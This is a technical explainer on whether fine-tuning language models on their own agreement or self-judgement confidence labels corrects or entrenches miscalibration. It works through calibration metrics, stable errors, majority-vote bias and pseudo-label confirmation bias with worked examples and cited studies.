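# Does training a model on its own confidence labels correct its miscalibration or entrench it?

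## What is self-labeled introspection training, and what is it meant to fix?

Self-labeled introspection training teaches a language model to report how likely its own answers are to be right. Each training example pairs a question with a confidence figure that comes from the model itself. The developer usually has the model answer the same question many times and uses the share of answers that agree, which doesn't require checking whether any of them is correct. After training, the model gives a confidence figure directly. Its *stated confidence* is the probability it reports that its answer is correct, whether in words, as a number, or through a small output layer that the developer adds and trains.

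Self-labeled introspection training is meant to fix miscalibration. Suppose a model answers 300 questions, says it is 95% confident in each answer, and gets 200 right. A user who trusts that number would expect about 15 mistakes, but the model made 100.

*Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) describes such a case. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave every output a confidence of 0.95, though the reported calibration error implies that it was right about 78% of the time. Larger models do somewhat better. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) tested four models that were current at the start of 2026 on 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. GPT-5.2 got 133 right and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 131. The scoring adds the stated confidence percentage when an answer is right, subtracts it when the answer is wrong, and averages over the questions.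 A model with GPT-5.2's accuracy that always gave the same confidence could score at most 33 points. GPT-5.2 scored 42.7, so its confidence carried some information about which answers were wrong. Long reasoning before the answer also seems to help. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested six reasoning models on six datasets and found them better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts.

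Ordinary training causes part of the miscalibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, observed that a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower its training loss by raising the probabilities of its predictions, which pushes it toward overconfidence. Tuning on human preferences can also affect calibration. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, found that large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this tuning and badly calibrated after it. Adjusting the temperature, a single number that flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities, largely corrected the problem.

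### Scoring a confidence number

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Guo and colleagues define it as perfect when, for every value $p$,

$$P(\text{answer is correct} \mid \text{stated confidence} = p) = p.$$

Answers given at 80% are then right 80% of the time. No finite test can check this for every $p$, so researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare, within each bin, the average confidence with the share of correct answers. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bin:

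$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $n$ is the number of answers and $B_m$ is the set that falls in bin $m$. Figures from different papers do not always compare. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, and Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SaySelf*, give the name ECE to a formula with no bins at all, which averages the gap answer by answer. Under that formula a model that says two-thirds and is right two-thirds of the time scores 0.44 instead of 0.

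*Discrimination* is a different virtue: how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the level of the numbers. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer received higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The *Brier score* mixes the two virtues. It is the mean squared distance between the stated confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

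$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. The table shows how far these measures can diverge for the model with 200 right answers out of 300. It keeps the model's answers fixed and changes only its stated confidence. ECE uses ten bins of equal width.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on every answer | 0.283 | 0.500 | 0.303 |
| 66.7% on every answer | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.222 |
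| 98% on the right answers, 92% on the wrong ones | 0.293 | 1.000 | 0.282 |
| 85% on 200 answers (170 right), 30% on the other 100 (30 right) | 0.000 | 0.775 | 0.155 |

Suppose a model gets two-thirds of its answers right. If it always states 66.7% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. If it states 98% for right answers and 92% for wrong ones, it separates them perfectly, yet its calibration error is slightly worse than if it always stated 95%. Shifting all the numbers while keeping their order doesn't change AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. This is why general overconfidence is fairly easy to fix, but confidence in wrong answers specifically is not.

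Real systems show the same split. Kadavath and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model on trivia to predict whether it could answer a question, then tested those predictions on arithmetic. AUROC was high, at 0.928, but the Brier score was 0.194. Adding arithmetic to the training lowered the Brier score to 0.042, while AUROC had little room to rise.

### From questions to a new stated confidence

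The pipeline starts with a pool of questions, which don't need reference answers. The model answers each question $k$ times, with some randomness so that its answers can differ. The developer condenses those answers into one label between 0 and 1. Some pipelines then drop questions whose labels look unreliable or unhelpful. Next, the developer fine-tunes the model to produce the label when given the question, either alone or with an answer. The trained model can then state its new confidence in a single pass, without repeated sampling. The developer can stop there, or compute new labels from the trained model and train again. Each cycle of labeling and training is called a *round*.

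Everything of interest happens in the labeling. The name *self-computed label* covers any confidence target derived from the model's own outputs, and three kinds matter here. Let $r_1, \dots, r_k$ be the sampled answers to a question $q$, and let $\tilde r$ be the model's main answer, the one it gives with the randomness off or the one it gives most often. (The most frequent answer is the *modal answer*.)

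The *agreement label* is the share of samples that match the main answer:

$$c_{\text{agree}}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[\,r_i \text{ matches } \tilde r\,].$$

Self-labeled introspection training uses no answer key, but someone or something must decide whether two answers match. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, drew twenty samples per question and used a larger model to match them. Deciding that two answers mean the same thing doesn't establish that either is true.

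The *self-judgement label* is the model's own estimate, when asked, of whether a given answer $r$ is correct:

$$c_{\text{self}}(q, r) = P_{\text{model}}(\text{"True"} \mid q, r).$$

Kadavath and colleagues call this quantity P(True). They show the model a question and a proposed answer, then measure the probability it assigns to the option "True". Without worked examples in the prompt, the estimates were poorly calibrated and close to 50% for typical answers. Adding a few examples improved them, as did showing the model several of its other sampled answers for comparison.

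The *graded label* is the share of samples that an answer key marks correct. Writing $G(q)$ for the set of correct answers,

$$c_{\text{graded}}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[\,r_i \in G(q)\,].$$

The model still produces the answers, but an external source grades them, and this is the only one of the three labels that contains outside information. An *outside label* is any correctness judgement that does not come from the model being trained.

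Suppose a model, asked ten times for the capital of Australia, answers Sydney eight times and Canberra twice. The agreement label is 0.8 and the graded label is 0.2. If it instead answers Canberra eight times and Sydney twice, both labels are 0.8. For questions with one right answer, the two labels differ only when the model's most common answer is wrong, because the agreement label then measures how often the model repeats its mistake. For questions with many right answers, the agreement label can instead be too low. Kadavath and colleagues give an example from the researcher Owain Evans, in which a model is asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about three times in four, but its samples will hardly ever agree.

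*Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues, 2026) shows how little outside material the pipeline needs. The method interrupts a reasoning model working on competition mathematics at points where it writes "Wait", and makes it commit to a trial answer. The label is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens (word fragments) of that answer, rounded up to the next 2%. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to state that percentage and nothing else, and the developers update the labels each round. Like agreement, this score reflects how readily the model would produce the same answer again, but it runs higher. For example, a five-token answer that the model would give half the time scores 0.87. Hosseini and colleagues say they do not treat the score as a calibrated probability. They wanted shorter reasoning, and the method cut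 tokens by up to 25% at about the same accuracy.

Although that training targeted only the confidence figure, it also changed how the model worked toward its answers, so confidence training may not leave the answers themselves unchanged. Some methods change the answers on purpose. *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of methods that train a model to prefer the reasoning paths whose answers win a majority vote among its samples. Self-labeled introspection training instead uses agreement among the samples to determine what the model learns to report about its answers.

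### Where the practice came from

Early work relied on answer keys. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow its answers to arithmetic problems with a confidence level such as "61%" or "medium". Each label was based on the model's measured accuracy on that type of problem, so every two-digit multiplication got the same label. They acknowledge that "10 × 10 = 100" can therefore receive a low-confidence label, because most problems of its type are hard for the model. On a test set with several correct answers per question, the trained model's confidence had a mean squared error (the Brier score) of 0.220, against 0.341 for a baseline that always gave the same confidence. On harder multiplication and division, it did no better than the baseline.

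Two months later, Kadavath and colleagues measured a model's accuracy on single questions instead of types of problem. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and graded them. If 20 were correct, they added 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know" to the training set. The resulting predictor was well calibrated on trivia but often poorly calibrated elsewhere, usually because it was underconfident.

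The use of agreement among samples came from work on raising accuracy. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method of sampling many lines of reasoning and taking the most common answer. Its conclusion mentions uncertainty estimates as a side benefit.

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) applied that idea to the labels. The main version of the method compares one answer per question with the answer key and trains the model to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" accordingly. A variant instead samples ten answers, computes their entropy (a measure of spread that is zero when all ten agree), and marks the more uncertain half of the questions "unsure". The variant generally did better than the original at ranking right answers above wrong ones. In both versions, however, the text before "I am sure" is the correct answer from the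 key, so this result does not prove that a model can label itself. In the variant, a question that the model gets wrong in the same way ten times would enter the training set with the right answer, marked "sure", so the key could still correct the model's answer even though it no longer determined the confidence label.

Xu and colleagues used an answer key to set the confidence labels. They took 100 samples for each of 90,000 questions, grouped similar answers, and set each label to the size of the group containing the correct answer. They dropped questions that the model got wrong in every sample. They report that after training on these labels, the model tended toward uniform confidence levels and sometimes gave wrong answers higher confidence. A second stage then rewarded the model using a Brier-type formula, again based on the answer key.

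"Introspection training" also refers to training models to predict their own behavior, and confidence training may not produce introspection in the full sense. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend causally on the internal state it describes, without that dependence running through the model's own visible output. A model could meet the accuracy requirement without reading its own state, for example by learning to report 40% confidence on questions about minor rivers. Kadavath and colleagues had the same concern. When they compared two models of similar ability trained on different data, each was slightly better at predicting its own knowledge than the other's.

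### Two things a confidence number can be true to

*Factual calibration* means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is correct, while *faithful calibration* means that stated confidence matches the model's own uncertainty. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) formally defined faithful calibration as requiring the decisiveness of each assertion's wording to match the model's intrinsic confidence in that assertion. Researchers usually estimate intrinsic confidence from how much the model's samples vary. Current models do poorly by this standard. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the best of them at 0.5 to 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 means that the wording has no connection to the model's confidence.

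A model's stated confidence can be faithful without being calibrated, or calibrated without being faithful. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) stress this distinction in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, which sets out to train for faithfulness. A model that answers Sydney on nine samples out of ten and states 90% confidence is faithful but factually wrong. The arithmetic labels of Lin and colleagues can produce the opposite mismatch. A model that reports low confidence in 10 × 10 = 100 may be well calibrated over multiplication problems as a group, yet unfaithful on this one because it would give the same answer every time.

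How well self-computed labels work depends mostly on whether a developer wants the model to report its own uncertainty or to predict whether its answers are correct. If the aim is to report uncertainty, the agreement label is close to the target itself and differs from it mostly because of sampling noise. With twenty samples, a true agreement rate of 70% yields a label that is typically off by ten points. If the aim is to predict correctness, agreement is only a proxy. It is often a good one, because a model that keeps changing its answer is usually guessing, but the procedure never checks the answers against the truth.

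A *stable error* is a wrong answer that the model gives on nearly every sample, so its agreement label is close to 1. If training on that label leads the model to state 98% confidence, the training has met the faithful aim but failed the factual one. A paper that measures only faithfulness therefore cannot show whether its training entrenches mistakes. Entrenchment should be judged by the factual aim, because people who rely on an answer mostly need to know whether it is true.

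### Correction and entrenchment, in measurable terms

Researchers can measure both outcomes by testing the model on held-out questions before and after training, and scoring its answers against a key not used in training.

*Correction* means that stated confidence moves closer to actual correctness. ECE and the Brier score fall, AUROC rises, and the model becomes less confident in its wrong answers, including those it gets wrong every time. *Entrenchment* means that confidence in stable errors stays as high or rises, or that those errors become harder to change.

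Average scores alone cannot distinguish correction from entrenchment. Suppose that 40 of the 100 mistakes made by the model that says 95% on all 300 answers are stable errors. After learning its agreement labels perfectly, the model states 98% on the 200 right answers, 98% on the 40 stable errors, and 40% on the 60 mistakes where its samples scatter. ECE falls from 0.283 to 0.197, AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the Brier score falls from 0.303 to 0.160. All three metrics improve, but confidence in the stable errors has risen by three points and still matches confidence in the right answers. A test for entrenchment therefore has to identify the stable errors before training and track them separately.

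A second test is needed to show whether confidence training has made errors harder to change. Researchers can challenge the model on its stable errors, show it a document that contradicts them, or train it further on the right answers, and count how many of the errors change before and after the confidence training. They should separately count how many right answers the model abandons. When Saadat and Nemzer replied "Are you sure?" to every answer, GPT-5.2 dropped from 133 correct answers to 67, because it abandoned 72 right answers and corrected only 6 of its 67 wrong ones. Training that made such a model hold on to all its answers more firmly would raise its score after the challenge, even if it no longer corrected any mistakes.

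## Which errors can a model's own answers not reveal?

An agreement label can be wrong because the developer drew too few answers to learn what the model usually says, or because what the model usually says is false. Drawing more answers fixes only the first problem, so some errors will still be in the labels when training begins.

### Why more samples do not fix a wrong majority

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works this out for the related practice of training a model toward the answers that win its own majority vote. To keep the algebra short, the paper assumes that every question has only two possible answers. Let $\rho(q)$ be the probability that one sampled answer to question $q$ is right, and let $k$ be the number of samples, which is odd so that no vote ties.

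*Majority bias*, $B(q)$, is 1 if the model's modal answer is wrong, which here means $\rho(q) < 1/2$, and 0 otherwise. *Sampling variation*, $V_k(q)$, is the probability that the winner among the $k$ samples differs from the answer the model would give most often in the long run. (The paper's own names are population-majority bias and finite-rollout variation, a rollout being one sampled answer.) The probability that the vote is wrong is then

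$$U_k(q) = (1-B(q))\,V_k(q) + B(q)\,(1-V_k(q)) = B(q) + (1-2B(q))\,V_k(q).$$

If the modal answer is right, the vote fails only when the samples happen to mislead, so $U_k = V_k$. If the modal answer is wrong, the vote succeeds only when the samples happen to mislead, so $U_k = 1 - V_k$. Sampling variation shrinks exponentially as samples accumulate:

$$V_k(q) \le \exp\!\left(-2k\,\bigl|\rho(q)-\tfrac12\bigr|^2\right).$$

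Suppose a model is right on 70% of its samples for one question and on 30% for another. On the first question, a majority vote is wrong about 16% of the time with 5 samples and less than 2% of the time with 25. On the second, the same increase raises the chance of a wrong vote from 84% to 98%. As the number of samples grows, the share of wrong votes over a whole set of questions approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is wrong, as long as no question is too close to an even split.

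The model that answered Sydney eight times out of ten could have given the same samples if Sydney were Australia's capital, so any formula that uses only the samples must return the same label in both cases. Wang and colleagues call majority bias "generally unidentifiable without external supervision". Their training method only tries to limit the damage from sampling variation, and one of their test runs ended with near-total agreement and zero accuracy.

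The result also holds with more than two possible answers. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the vote settles on the answer the model is most likely to give, however many are possible. They analyzed 256 answers from Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. At least one answer was right on 88% of the problems, but the accuracy of the vote leveled off at 45% after about 64 samples. On more than half of the problems where the vote was right, most of the individual answers were wrong, but they differed from one another enough that the right answer was still the most common.

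An agreement label records both the most common answer and the share of samples that gave it. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) prove in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* that this share converges to the probability of the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is correct. With few samples, the share is also too high on average if the developer picks the main answer from the same samples, because chance helps decide which answer is most common. For a model equally likely to give either of two answers, the average label is 0.75 with three samples and still 0.59 with twenty.

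A stable error requires one particular wrong answer that attracts most of the probability. If a model spread its mistakes evenly over three wrong answers, none of them could exceed a third, so any agreement above that level would guarantee a right answer. Khanbayov and Kurban measured the spread in three models that read charts. Where the most common answer was wrong, the mistakes were so concentrated that agreement would typically have had to exceed 67% to 75% to guarantee a right answer, and about half the cases needed an even higher threshold. Measuring the spread also requires an answer key.

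### What a perfectly trained report learns

Now suppose that confidence training works as well as it possibly can. The developer trains the model's stated confidence $f(q)$ to minimize its squared distance from the label $c$, which varies a little with the samples drawn. For each question, the expected loss splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(q)-c)^2 \mid q\bigr] = \bigl(f(q)-\mathbb{E}[c\mid q]\bigr)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(c\mid q).$$

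The report can't change the variance. The first term reaches zero when $f(q) = \mathbb{E}[c \mid q]$, so the best possible report equals the expected label, and its error is the label's error:

$$f^*(q) - P(\text{correct}\mid q) = \mathbb{E}[c_{\text{agree}}\mid q] - P(\text{correct}\mid q).$$

Training helps by averaging out the sampling noise, but it passes the full gap between agreement and accuracy on to the model. Pipelines that teach the model to write its confidence as text use a different loss, which also rewards matching the labels and has no term for correctness.

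Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states 95% confidence every time. It answers 60 correctly on every sample. On another 25, it gives the same wrong answer in 90% of samples. On the remaining 15, its answers vary more. The most common answer to each appears in 40% of samples and is right for 6 of the 15 questions, so overall accuracy is 66%. The table compares the number of right answers with the number that the model's stated confidence implies, before training and after perfect training on agreement labels.

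| Questions | Right answers | Implied by 95% everywhere | Implied by agreement labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 right on every sample | 60 | 57 | 60 |
| 25 stable errors | 0 | 23.75 | 22.5 |
| 15 scattered | 6 | 14.25 | 6 |
| All 100 | 66 | 95 | 88.5 |
| ECE | | 0.29 | 0.225 |

Training fully corrects the confidence on 75 of the questions. All of the remaining miscalibration is in the 25 stable errors, whose confidence has fallen from 95% to 90%. A user who checks only answers with confidence below 80% would now catch 9 of the 34 mistakes, up from none, but would still miss the other 25. Drawing a thousand samples per question instead of ten would only bring those 25 labels closer to 90%.

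AUROC looks much better, rising from 0.5 to 0.92, because the right answers at 100% now rank above the stable errors at 90%. But that gain depends on the model reproducing a ten-point difference between two kinds of question that may look alike. If it can't tell them apart and gives all 85 questions their average label of 97%, AUROC drops to 0.59, ECE stays at 0.225, and the stable errors get more confidence than they had before training.

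Even reporting 66% confidence on every answer would get a slightly better Brier score than the report trained on agreement (0.224 against 0.239), but the developer would need an answer key to know to use 66%.

An answer key would also change the individual labels. Each stable error would be labelled 10% at most, because no more than a tenth of the samples could be right. In *From Sampling to Cognition*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) use a key but deliberately give some credit for firm false beliefs, because they want stated confidence to reflect what the model believes. When none of ten samples is right, their default label is 25% if all ten agree and close to zero if all ten differ. A label based on agreement alone would be 100% for a unanimous error.

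### How common stable errors are

The example assumes that about three-quarters of the model's mistakes are stable, but measured shares vary widely. In *Confidently Wrong*, Richard Wang (2026) tested three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on FinQA, a set of about 6,100 usable questions that require calculations from company filings. He resampled each answer eight times and called it unanimous if all eight samples matched the original. The fourth column below is calculated from his figures.

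| Model | Accuracy | Unanimous and wrong, of all answers | Unanimous, of all errors | AUROC of agreement | AUROC of self-judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70% | 19% | 63% | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68% | 14% | 44% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 5% | 13% | 0.82 | 0.70 |

Across the three models, agreement separates right answers from wrong ones better when fewer of a model's errors are stable, as the derivation predicts. It works best for the least accurate model and worst for the most accurate. Three models can't establish a rule, but they show that a developer can't assume agreement will be a good label just because the model is accurate.

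Scale doesn't seem to remove the errors a model makes consistently. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. It counted an error as self-consistent if 15 further samples all meant the same thing as the model's main answer. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent ones stayed level or rose slightly. So as models improve, self-consistent errors make up a growing share of the mistakes that remain. The count depends on the sampling settings, and the study used a low temperature, which makes it easier for all the samples to agree.

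Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that models often agreed with themselves on wrong answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Participants in a graduate course drew 50 samples per question. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer (high agreement), and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 gave a high-agreement wrong answer for every participant who ran them. GPT-4.1-mini was about as accurate but reached high agreement less often, and 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. In a check on 48 questions, 36% of Claude Opus 4.7's high-agreement answers were also wrong, and some high-agreement errors recurred across the two companies' models.

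Ding's figures probably overstate how many of these errors reflect firm false beliefs. A few of the answer keys look ambiguous or mistaken. Some of the agreement also came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's majority answer changed in content on 44% of the 48 questions tested, so an error can be stable under resampling and still depend on how the question is laid out.

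Strong models make few errors of any kind on easier material. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5's first answers were right 97.3% of the time, and a vote over five samples raised that to 99.0%. The study reports that when GPT-5 missed a question, it typically gave the same wrong answer all five times. That can be true only of the ten or so questions it still missed after voting, because voting corrected 18 of its roughly 28 initial mistakes, and the answers to those can't have been unanimous. Agreement labels would therefore have marked most of the initial mistakes as uncertain and assigned nearly full confidence to most of the rest.

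Question difficulty seems to matter more than model strength alone. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) tested panels of voting agents on medical questions, so its figures are not directly comparable with repeated samples from one model. The panels were unanimous less often on harder questions, and their unanimous answers were much less reliable. On three benchmarks, 13% to 22% of unanimous answers were wrong. On the hardest benchmark, MedXpertQA, the panel was still unanimous on 29% of the questions, and 79% of those answers were wrong.

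### When agreement is a worse target than the report it replaces

Training on agreement labels makes sense only if agreement is a better guide to correctness than the confidence the model already reports. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions. Each model gave a confidence figure with its answer, judged that answer in a separate request, and then answered the question three more times. After checking every apparent error by hand, the researchers reclassified seven answers as correct and dropped one disputed question.

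| Signal | AUROC, DeepSeek | AUROC, Sonnet | ECE, DeepSeek | ECE, Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct stated confidence | 0.956 | 0.937 | 0.029 | 0.048 |
| Self-judgement | 0.920 | 0.959 | 0.133 | 0.075 |
| Agreement of three samples | 0.765 | 0.790 | 0.064 | 0.144 |

Agreement between an answer and three extra samples was much worse than direct stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, and it was also less well calibrated. All three extra samples repeated the original mistake on four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Sonnet got only 8% of the questions wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.08 of its agreement ECE of 0.144. The rest must come from right answers that the extra samples failed to match.

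If these results hold more widely, a developer who trained either model on agreement would replace a good report with a worse one. But the evidence is thin. With only eight errors, moving one from the top of the confidence ranking to the bottom changes AUROC by 0.125, and the whole gap for Sonnet is 0.147. Agreement across three samples is also a crude measure, since it has only four possible values. A wrong answer that a model gives 80% of the time will appear in all three samples about half the time, so some of the six unanimous errors may not be very stable. And because training averages over sampling noise, a model trained on many such labels could rank answers better than the raw three-sample scores do, though not by lowering confidence in errors that are truly stable.

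The ranking differs for other models. On 50 GPQA questions, Ding found that GPT-4.1-mini's agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for self-judgement, though the margins of error overlap widely. On competition mathematics, the few confidence figures Ding could extract were nearly constant, averaging 92%. Training on agreement labels would lose little useful information if a model's stated confidence is nearly constant, but it may lose a lot if that confidence already tracks the model's errors. A developer can't tell which case applies without grading some answers.

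### Do self-judgement labels escape the problem?

Self-judgement draws on more than the count of matching answers. A model might give the same wrong answer every time and still assign it a low probability of being correct when asked, so the argument about identical samples doesn't rule out useful self-judgement labels. But the derivation still applies, so a report trained on self-judgement converges to the expected self-judgement, including its errors. If self-judgement assigned the 25 stable errors in the example 70% instead of 90%, and everything else stayed the same, ECE after training would be 0.175 instead of 0.225.

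In the trivia comparison, self-judgement ranked answers much better than agreement did, but its scores were less reliable as probabilities. DeepSeek's self-judgements averaged 78% on answers that were right 91% of the time, so a model trained on them would learn to be underconfident. The scores also changed with the wording of the request. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked about it in two other ways, once with a paraphrase and once by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. The scores moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, depending on the model and wording, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. The paraphrase raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944, while the two new wordings lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909. More samples with the same wording would not remove this error, because every label would share it.

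Stable errors are a harder test of self-judgement. Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each of four models, one whose errors were all self-consistent and one whose errors were all inconsistent, with the same number of errors in each. Across the models and datasets, self-judgement had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.85 on the inconsistent errors and 0.53 to 0.75 on the self-consistent ones. A measure of how much the samples varied in meaning dropped from 0.82–0.92 to 0.36–0.54, which is about chance or below. Self-judgement therefore keeps some information about stable errors that agreement lacks, but it is less accurate on them than on inconsistent errors, even though stable errors are where a developer needs it most.

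The financial results are less encouraging. Among unanimous FinQA answers, the best signal of error that Richard Wang found in a model's outputs, including its self-judgement, had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.62. Pressing the model to reconsider may add little. In *Unanimously Wrong*, an instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers, although variation in the written reasoning behind those answers gave a weak signal, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

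A model's internal activations contain more information about its errors than its answers do. Wang trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads those activations, and it reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.77 on the unanimous FinQA answers. Part of that comes from surface features of the text, since the same kind of probe scored 0.63 on a network with random weights in a pilot test. The rest suggests that a model's activations can contain evidence against an answer it gives every time. Training the probe took thousands of answers graded against a key, and a probe trained on one financial benchmark scored 0.07 to 0.16 lower on another.

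## Why do models trained on their own predictions reinforce their mistakes?

A model trained on agreement labels inherits the errors in those labels. Years earlier, researchers working on image classifiers found a worse problem that they call *confirmation bias*. A classifier trained on its own predictions can become more certain of its mistakes and harder to correct.

This problem arises in semi-supervised learning, where a developer has a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. A *pseudo-label* is a model's prediction used as a training label, in place of a label from a person or an answer key.

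### Training on the top class

Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, gave the method its simplest form. The network looks at an unlabeled image and assigns a probability to each class. The developer takes the class with the highest probability, treats it as the true label, and trains the network on it alongside the labeled images. Lee recomputed these labels after every weight update, so each change in the network could change what it learned next. The loss has two parts:

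$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labeled}} \ell(y, f) \;+\; \alpha(t)\,\frac{1}{n'}\sum_{\text{unlabeled}} \ell(y', f),$$

where $f$ is the network's output, $y$ a true label, $y'$ a pseudo-label, and $n$ and $n'$ the number of labeled and unlabeled images in the batch. The weight $\alpha(t)$ stayed at zero for the first 100 passes through the data and then climbed to 3 by pass 600, which gave the true labels a head start.

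With 600 labeled handwritten digits, the method cut the error rate from 8.57% to 5.03%. The network also became more certain, as the average entropy, or spread, of its output on test images fell from 0.0317 to 0.0114. Lee didn't report entropy separately for right and wrong predictions, so we can't tell whether the network also became more certain about the 5% it still got wrong.

Lee described pseudo-labeling as equivalent in effect to entropy regularization, which Grandvalet and Bengio had proposed in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* in 2004. Their criterion rewards a model for fitting the labeled data and penalizes it for being uncertain about the unlabeled data:

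$$C(\theta) = \sum_{\text{labeled}} \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\text{unlabeled}} H\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\bigr),$$

where $H$ is entropy and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They showed that earlier self-training methods amount to fixing $\lambda$ at 1.

Grandvalet and Bengio noted that unlabeled data provide no information about the right labels unless the developer assumes something about how inputs and labels are related. They assumed that classes form well-separated clusters, so a good boundary runs through regions with few examples. They also tested a case where this assumption fails because the true boundary cuts each of two clusters in half. A conventional mixture model, which fits a cluster to each class, got steadily worse as they added unlabeled points. The entropy method did about as well as training on the labeled points alone, because cross-validation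 on those points set $\lambda$ close to zero, which made the method mostly ignore the unlabeled ones. A developer without labeled points could not have run that cross-validation.

### What one training step does

The effect of a pseudo-label follows from the gradient of the usual classification loss. Let $z_k$ be the network's score for class $k$, and let $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$ be the resulting probability. For a label $y$ whose entries sum to 1,

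$$L = -\sum_k y_k \log p_k = -\sum_k y_k z_k + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k.$$

A training step of size $\eta$ therefore changes each score by $\eta\,(y_k - p_k)$.

A *hard label* assigns all the probability to one class. If that class is the network's own top class $m$, a training step raises its score by $\eta(1-p_m)$ and lowers the score of every other class $k$ by $\eta p_k$. Neither expression depends on the correct class, so the step is the same whether the prediction is right or wrong.

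A *soft label* keeps the whole set of probabilities. If it equals the network's current prediction, then $y_k = p_k$ for every class and the gradient is zero, so training on it neither reinforces the network's mistake nor corrects it.

Suppose the network is given a picture of a dog and assigns 50% probability to cat, 30% to dog and 20% to fox. The table shows one training step with $\eta = 1$, as if training could adjust the scores directly.

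| Training target | Change in scores (cat, dog, fox) | New probabilities (cat, dog, fox) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label from the model: cat | +0.50, −0.30, −0.20 | 68%, 18%, 14% |
| Soft label equal to the prediction | 0, 0, 0 | 50%, 30%, 20% |
| Lower entropy | +0.17, −0.05, −0.12 | 56%, 27%, 17% |
| True label: dog | −0.50, +0.70, −0.20 | 28%, 56%, 15% |

After five steps on its own hard label, the network assigns 89% to cat and 6% to dog. The mistake has also become harder to undo. Putting dog in the lead now takes two steps on the true label, up from one at the start.

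Entropy equals the loss for a soft label that matches the prediction. The entropy row still differs from the soft-label calculation because the label changes with the prediction during entropy minimization, while the soft-label calculation holds it fixed. When the label can change, the network can lower its loss by becoming more certain, which raises the probability of the leading class.

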